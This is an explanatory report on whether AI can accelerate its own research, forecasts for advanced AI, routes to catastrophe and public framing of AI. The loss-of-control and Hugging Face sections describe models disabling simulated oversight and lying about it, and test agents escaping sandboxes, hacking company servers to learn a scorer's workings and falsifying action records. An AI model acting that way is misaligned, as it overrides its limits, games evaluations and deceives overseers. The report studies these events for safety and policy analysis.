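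More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but this may not speed up research. If a company uses the freed computing power to train more powerful models, and researchers must test ideas at close to full size, the experiments will grow too. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion would probably be impossible in that case. It's unclear whether researchers need such large tests. They can already predict a lot about big models from very small ones, but some ideas only prove useful in big models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains in big models than in small ones.

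Long training runs also limit the pace, since a large run can take three months or more. In the example with r = 1.2, the sixth doubling begins less than two years after the start and takes three months, and every later doubling would have to be quicker. Companies could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding more efficient ways to train.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that progress can't reach infinity by a particular date unless the time for each trip round the loop rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity on a particular date. A minimum training time would therefore rule out the infinite case but still allow very fast progress. Even a loop that doubled efficiency every three months, without speeding up, would raise it 16-fold a year, compared with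 estimates of about three- to tenfold a year for recent years.

Some research tasks may resist automation and hold back the rest, like the site visits in the architects' office. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the research, then progress stalls at the parts it can't improve. AI will probably help most with work that is quick to check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model. The skill forecasters most often expect to resist automation is research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth testing.

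Data could be a bottleneck as well. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Biology gives slower and noisier feedback. AI might therefore become extremely good at AI research but improve much less at work whose results take months to appear, and the wider economy could change little at first.

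### How much research can AI do now?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. But a 50% success rate is low for work that nobody checks, and METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at an 80% success rate was only about an hour.

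In METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extend the faster trend to mid-2028, when it implies that AI could complete research projects lasting several months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every four months would lead to about nine months of full-time work by June 2028, while doubling every seven months would lead to about five weeks.

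METR's tasks can no longer measure the time horizons of the best models. METR needs a model to fail enough tasks to estimate the length at which it starts failing, and the set has too few long tasks for that. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it calls any figure above that unreliable. The faster trend may have continued since then, but this test can't show whether it has.

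More recent evidence comes mostly from AI companies' own reports. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development its model Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimated share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which makes the estimates hard for outsiders to trust.

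Even if the index is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If 26% of the work became instant and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with the index.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high.

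Staff surveys are generally weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI automated all of it.

OpenAI's researchers now use AI heavily. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, though spending is weak evidence of what the company got for the money. In November, OpenAI rated its new Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement, according to *2027*, a piece by the blogger therandomarchivist.

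AI agents have done less well in independent tests. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have since come out. The failure is still informative because the agents completed the coding but fell short in the part of research that is hardest to score automatically.

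METR ran a narrower test using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR's very uncertain estimate is that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. The Decoder reports that six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions when they started from a highly optimised version. At that rate, human researchers would have achieved about a 4% improvement for $10,000.

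*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The agent may find the easy improvements very quickly, like apples on low branches, which looks impressive on a problem nobody has worked on before. That speed tells us little about how well it would find harder improvements, and the contest METR used had very few easy ones left.

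### Has the loop started?

AI has begun to help with AI research, but earlier computers helped too. It is harder to tell whether the help is now strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and have made a rough attempt to measure how close it is.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must roughly double the productivity of AI research, which requires a gain of at least 15% per point. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about 50%, so each round of improvement is weaker than the last.

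The 15% threshold assumes that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, so that r is 1. Ho and Whitfill's average of about 1.4 would lower the threshold to about 11%, still above the estimated gain. Their highest estimate, 1.9, would lower it to about 8%, which is below the estimated gain, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough, and they think the gain per point has been rising. AI research had probably not crossed the threshold by September 2026, but it was too close for anyone to be confident.

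In November, METR published a report based on work inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes a summary of it by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

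That is better evidence than a staff survey because it comes from outsiders with access to the company. It also suggests the pace picked up after the system card, or that the two sources used different measures. But a twofold speed-up doesn't prove the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic was adding chips and staff throughout, and a better tool can double the speed of research without causing further acceleration.

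### How soon do forecasters expect it?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. All its forecasters now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

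The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Less than a year later, the group moved its dates earlier, and the largest single reason was a METR estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3. It is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but revisions this large show how much the dates depend on a few uncertain numbers. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

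In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates. It asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the most accurate forecasters. Combining the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

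| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI that can do months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, if the faster trend continues |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

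Different definitions explain some of the gap. AI could take over AI research years before it could outperform good lawyers, architects and accountants, especially if the loop mostly improves skills that a computer can check. But the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is about as demanding as the Institute's, and the dates are still more than 20 years apart. The two groups also disagree about how much a speed-up in AI research would carry over into other work.

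The Institute's panel also answered in April and May, before Anthropic published its index and METR published its report from inside the company. Experts who saw that evidence might now give earlier dates. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

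## How could such a transformation go badly?

Researchers who worry about advanced AI mostly describe one of four routes to disaster. AI systems could escape human control. People could use them to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. A small group could use them to seize power. Or people could slowly lose influence over their own societies, without any single catastrophic event. Each route requires several steps, so it is no more likely than its least likely step.

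### Loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by over 100 experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to do so, and people must have put them somewhere they can do serious damage, such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform.

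The second condition could be met even though no company wants a disobedient product, because developers don't write a model's aims into it line by line. They reward good behaviour in training and hope the model has learned the right lesson. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made a system better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

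Mistakes like these are harmless in a game. They would matter more in a system that could make long-term plans, because almost any aim is harder to achieve after someone has switched the system off or retrained it. Such a system might hide what it was doing or resist correction, even without malice or consciousness.

The transformation could go badly if a company trained a very capable system with slightly wrong aims, missed the problem in testing, and gave the system access to something important. The system could then act on its aims, and people could fail to stop it. That last step seems the least likely, because people can cut off the power and restore their backups. But a capable system might behave well until it had copied itself somewhere else.

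There is some laboratory evidence that people could lose control of AI, but it is limited. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, though that instruction comes close to telling them to break rules. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, also found that models' attempts at such misbehaviour usually failed in basic ways or were caught. They judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

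### The Hugging Face incident

Stronger evidence about behaviour came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they got into other companies' systems too.

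METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was only to learn how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked. Many had impossible exercises and had found a way to cheat, but they believed the scorer would reject it. OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack gained them nothing.

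The agents' written reasoning is more worrying than their aim. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One hesitated over harming a real company's systems, then took part after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few refused. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, but they were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) likewise thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

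OpenAI missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp how serious that was. OpenAI was also not running its system for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Instead, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

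Hugging Face did better, finding the intrusion itself and announcing it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. OpenAI then locked away the main model involved, paused some training and made monitoring compulsory for tests in which its strongest models use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

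Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Commentators disagree about what the breach means. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames neglect of basic engineering. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products sound powerful. A Lawfare piece observes that OpenAI's account of the danger also served as a product demonstration, though its author doesn't think OpenAI staged anything. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes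 its title from a term for failures that complicated systems tend to produce even when nobody intends harm. By contrast, one of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

Khlaaf's explanation and the alarming one can both be true. OpenAI did neglect its safeguards, and they mattered because of how the agents behaved without them. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. The incident is good evidence that agents will sometimes pursue a goal well past the limits set for them, in large groups and against a real company, but poor evidence that they want power or would knowingly hurt people. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have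 done worse things in other circumstances.

### From a breach to a catastrophe

Sceptics can point out that the agents in July would have had to do much more to threaten a whole society. They would have needed to keep running after OpenAI shut them down, and to have computers, electricity and money of their own. They would also have had to survive a search by governments, cloud companies and other AI systems, then do damage from which people could not recover. If there are five such steps and each has a 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed is about one in 400.

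Institutions also learn from failures. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already plan for intruders and breakdowns, and a frightening incident gives them a reason to spend more on defence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep AI a tool under their control without drastic new policies.

The one-in-400 figure is too low, however, because the steps aren't independent. A system clever enough to survive a shutdown would probably also be good at finding money and computers. The overall risk grows with the number of attempts. If there were 100 incidents, each with a one-in-400 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about one in five, assuming nobody improved their defences in between.

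AI companies would probably improve their monitoring and response, but perhaps not fast enough. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran two exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a leading AI company. Its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. OpenAI's eight-day delay a year later fits that finding.

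Experts still disagree widely about the overall risk. Bengio and colleagues reviewed work by some who think human extinction is plausible and by others who think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. The July incident is stronger evidence about how agents behave than about whether they could survive a determined effort to stop them.

### Biological and cyber attacks

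Even if an AI is obedient, someone could misuse it to gain the skill they need to do harm. For a biological attack, that person would have to get past the model's safeguards, obtain equipment and materials, do difficult laboratory work and release something that spreads before health authorities can contain it.

The laboratory work is probably the hardest part for a novice. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts in a test of troubleshooting virology procedures, which suggests AI could be a very good adviser. But written advice may not be enough for someone who has never handled living cells.

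Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

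Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These results are only partly reassuring, because the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

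The trial also had too few successes to detect a moderate effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attack harder. But it used models that are now more than a year old, and people with some training might get more out of AI because they can spot its mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

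In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Users can still sometimes get round such safeguards, and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles, and there is more evidence that AI helps with them. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. At the time, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. That finding is now out of date, because no human directed the more recent Hugging Face breach.

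The weakest step in this argument is from breaking into a computer to causing a catastrophe. Most intrusions lead to the loss of money and data rather than lives, and defenders can use AI as well. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, an ability that is just as useful for repairing flaws as for exploiting them. But a repair protects only those who install it, and hospitals and utilities often run old software for years. They also lack an agreed way to check whether an AI security tool is reliable, whereas an attacker can simply try one out. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

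### Concentration of power

Even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but the troops they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few senior people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The report's summary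 names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters, and includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

Replacing people is the least likely step in the two routes that involve the army. Armies buy equipment slowly, legislatures control their budgets, and other generals would resist a general who proposed a force of robots answering only to the president. Rival companies would probably have similar models. Davidson and colleagues' case is stronger if military competition makes governments hurry. A country that feared a rival's automated army might build its own before settling who would control it.

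No one has yet attempted a coup using secretly loyal AI, and the evidence for this risk is mostly theoretical. Researchers have trained models to follow simple hidden objectives, so secret loyalties are possible in principle. But nobody has shown that a plotter could hide one in a real product, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

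Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures make sense, but each extra organisation with access to a system that can design weapons increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it.

A coup could also lead to a loss of control of AI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, with few people to check what the systems were doing. If those systems had aims of their own, the plotters might be the first to lose out.

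### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how the transformation could go badly without plotters, terrorists or hostile machines. It starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it. Each will then depend a little less on people and have less reason to serve them.

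If a government got most of its revenue from taxing a few AI companies instead of wages, it would have a strong reason to keep those companies happy and less reason to listen to voters. People would then find it harder to change course, having lost the income and political influence they needed to do so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain of events that ends with displaced workers unable to afford basic necessities.

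Oil-rich countries offer a rough test of this idea. Several have governments that rely on oil revenue and largely ignore public opinion. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers. The comparison is only partial, though, because Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its schools, courts and army.

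The least plausible part of this scenario is that people would watch it happen and do nothing. They would still have votes in the early stages, and mass unemployment would probably bring protests, new taxes and restrictions on AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. A political backlash is one obvious way that advance could be interrupted. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is competition, since each step may benefit whoever takes it and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

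There is some evidence that individuals come to depend on AI. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But these findings about individuals don't show that a country could lose the ability to govern itself. A gradual loss of that ability would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic change. A steady fall in the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages would be one of the clearer warning signs.

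### Which harms cross borders?

An engineered epidemic would be the hardest harm to contain. A contagious disease released in one city could reach other continents within days, whatever the law in the country where a company had trained the AI model used to engineer it. A chemical weapon or a toxin that doesn't spread from person to person would do most of its damage near where it was used.

A cyberattack may shut down only one hospital, but the attacker may be on another continent, and the same software runs all over the world. The Hugging Face incident began as an experiment inside one company, and within five days agents had taken credentials from another company's servers in four regions. An accident like that is manageable as long as the developer can still shut the agents down, but no single government could shut down a system that had copied itself onto computers in several countries.

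A coup would hurt the citizens of one country first. It would threaten other countries if the AI that put the new rulers in power also gave them a large military advantage.

A gradual loss of human influence would begin locally, as individual companies and public agencies replaced people with AI. A national law could slow this at home, but the pressure to replace people would come partly from foreign competitors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that preventing the loss will take international coordination as well as domestic regulation.

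## How do commentators describe what is coming?

People who agree on the facts about AI can still describe them in ways that lead to different policies. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, some saw machines slipping out of human control and others saw bad engineering. Someone persuaded by the first description might want AI development to slow down, while someone who blamed bad engineering might be content with fines.

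Communication scholars call this choice of emphasis framing. In an influential 1993 article, Robert Entman wrote that people frame an issue by stressing whatever helps them define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In one of his examples, Americans who saw a foreign civil war in Cold War terms treated it as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as godless aggressors, and wanted the US government to back the other side. Entman added that a speech or article need not do all four.

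| Description | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to human survival | People lose control of superintelligence | Developers can't reliably set its aims | Nobody may gamble with everyone's life | Ban or slow development |
| Coming abundance | Disease, poverty, slow growth | Too little skilled thinking to go round | Needless delay costs lives | Build AI, carefully |
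| Race with China | A rival gets the best AI | Competition between states | Democracies should lead | Build faster, limit chip exports |
| Ordinary technology | Accidents, misuse, uneven benefits | Institutions adapt slowly | Drastic measures need strong evidence | Adapt existing rules |
| Industry hype | Present harms go unchecked | Companies sell the promise of AGI | The public pays for private gain | Regulate today's products and firms |
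| Threat to work, children and dignity | Lost jobs, stunted childhoods | Firms put efficiency before people | People matter more than output | Protect workers and children |

### Survival and abundance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state their central claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The political scientist James Fearon has made a good objection to such arguments, asking how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how likely the threat is, and the same reply could be made about dangers that never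 arrived.

Amodei (2026) warns of disaster, but he also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this happy outcome more than he argues for it.

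A stronger objection is that many problems persist for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Measles still kills roughly 100,000 people a year, although doctors have had a vaccine since the 1960s. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar point about an argument from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt has argued that humans aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so building more data centres for AI is more likely to work. But people would still have to agree to what the AI proposed and pay for it.

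### Open letters

In 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. It described a problem and made a moral judgement but proposed no remedy, which made it easy to sign.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, so support reached well beyond computer science. However, the statement didn't explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how a regulator would recognise superintelligence in time to stop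 it.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", from 28 July 2026, contained a milder request, but it came from people who build the technology. They wanted the US government to help create the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that Washington should support an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It had 1,224 signatures at the time, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later.

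Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) offers a game-theoretic explanation for why employees would ask a government to help slow down their own work. Suppose two companies would both prefer both slowing down to both racing. If one slows down alone, it loses customers and staff to the other, and the technology advances anyway. Each therefore keeps racing, whatever the other does, unless something binds them both.

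### The call to slow down

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast".

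He proposed three steps. Anthropic would begin by giving outside evaluators desks, badges and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. AI companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, which might require an exemption from antitrust law, since competitors normally can't agree to hold back a product. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states such as China.

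The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the replies to Dario Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators too, but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Elon Musk, who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, wrote, "Dario is right." Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

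Mark Zuckerberg was less keen on an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he had implied it was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. His example shows that a company can act alone when it finds a fault in its product, but it is a weaker answer to Amodei, who was worried about the speed of the whole industry.

### Is there a race with China?

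Amodei also worries that if democracies don't build powerful AI, authoritarian governments will. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, puts this more strongly, placing AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning a contest between a ruling power and a rising one. He adds that "the United States can compete—and win".

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing on safety grounds. He reasoned that if the United States were well ahead, it could give up some of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use the lead that way. They also think China might attack before the United States became dominant, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

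Commentators see three dangers in a race to develop advanced AI. The United States could lose it. The race could also start a war, partly because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might go into a crisis expecting to win. And whoever was ahead might cut corners on safety and lose control of the technology, in which case no country would win.

Rendall and colleagues think it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips, and China's public behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying that depicts a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation.

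This evidence has limits. A government racing in secret would also look calm in public, and the United States might sell chips to China to keep it dependent on American suppliers. No one seriously disputes that the two countries compete in AI products, chips and military uses. Rendall and colleagues' narrower claim still matters, because American politicians could start a race by insisting that one is already under way, which might make China feel it had to catch up.

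A proposal to slow AI development can look to a rival country like an attempt to stay ahead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Rendall and colleagues would start by sharing safety research, which is less threatening. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident.

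### Ordinary technology and ordinary harms

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology" and expect it to spread over decades, for the economic reasons given earlier. The best objection is that precedents such as the electric motor may not apply, because AI already does some of the work of AI research, whereas electric motors never helped engineers design better ones.

Pope Leo XIV is more concerned with how AI will affect people than with how powerful it will become. In May 2025, days after his election, he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". The following month he raised concerns about its effects on children's intellectual and neurological development. He has since written an encyclical about AI.

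CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) describes a July statement in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare for a change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They share the Pope's concern about work but attribute it to a much larger change.

It is hard to treat AI as a general threat to children because the same tools can also help them. Tutoring programs have done about as well as human tutors in some experiments, and chatbots have shown promise in reducing symptoms of depression and anxiety. That is a reason to regulate particular uses instead of condemning the technology. Defenders of human dignity can answer that average outcomes aren't all that matters, since a lonely teenager might feel better after talking to a chatbot every evening and still be missing something important.

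### The hype critique

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that people can use it to justify almost any sacrifice. The institute says companies cite AGI to attract investment, and governments use it as an excuse to wait instead of dealing with AI's current effects. It also says nurses and teachers lose influence over how employers use AI in their work because technologists are treated as the experts on everything.

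The Institute finds a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a programme to advance AI, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme failed to meet its goals. The Institute also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It believes people who warn of extinction make matters worse by advertising AI products as all-powerful.

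This critique explains why companies might exaggerate, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The survey is also more than a year old, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage even though no one had settled whether they were AGI. The claim that fear of future AI distracts from present harm is open to question too. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites recent studies suggesting that concern about one AI risk doesn't reduce concern about others and may even increase it.

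### How the press and AI professionals frame AI

To study how people make sense of AI in general, Anthis and colleagues collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles published between 2018 and mid-2024, and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. A computer model grouped words that appeared in similar contexts, and the researchers labelled the resulting topics. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part in both rounds.

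Researchers found three main debates about AI. The first, about method, was whether developers should build in expert rules or let abilities emerge from huge amounts of data and computing power. The second, about mind, was whether AI is a tool or something closer to a coworker. The third, about morality, was mostly about whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

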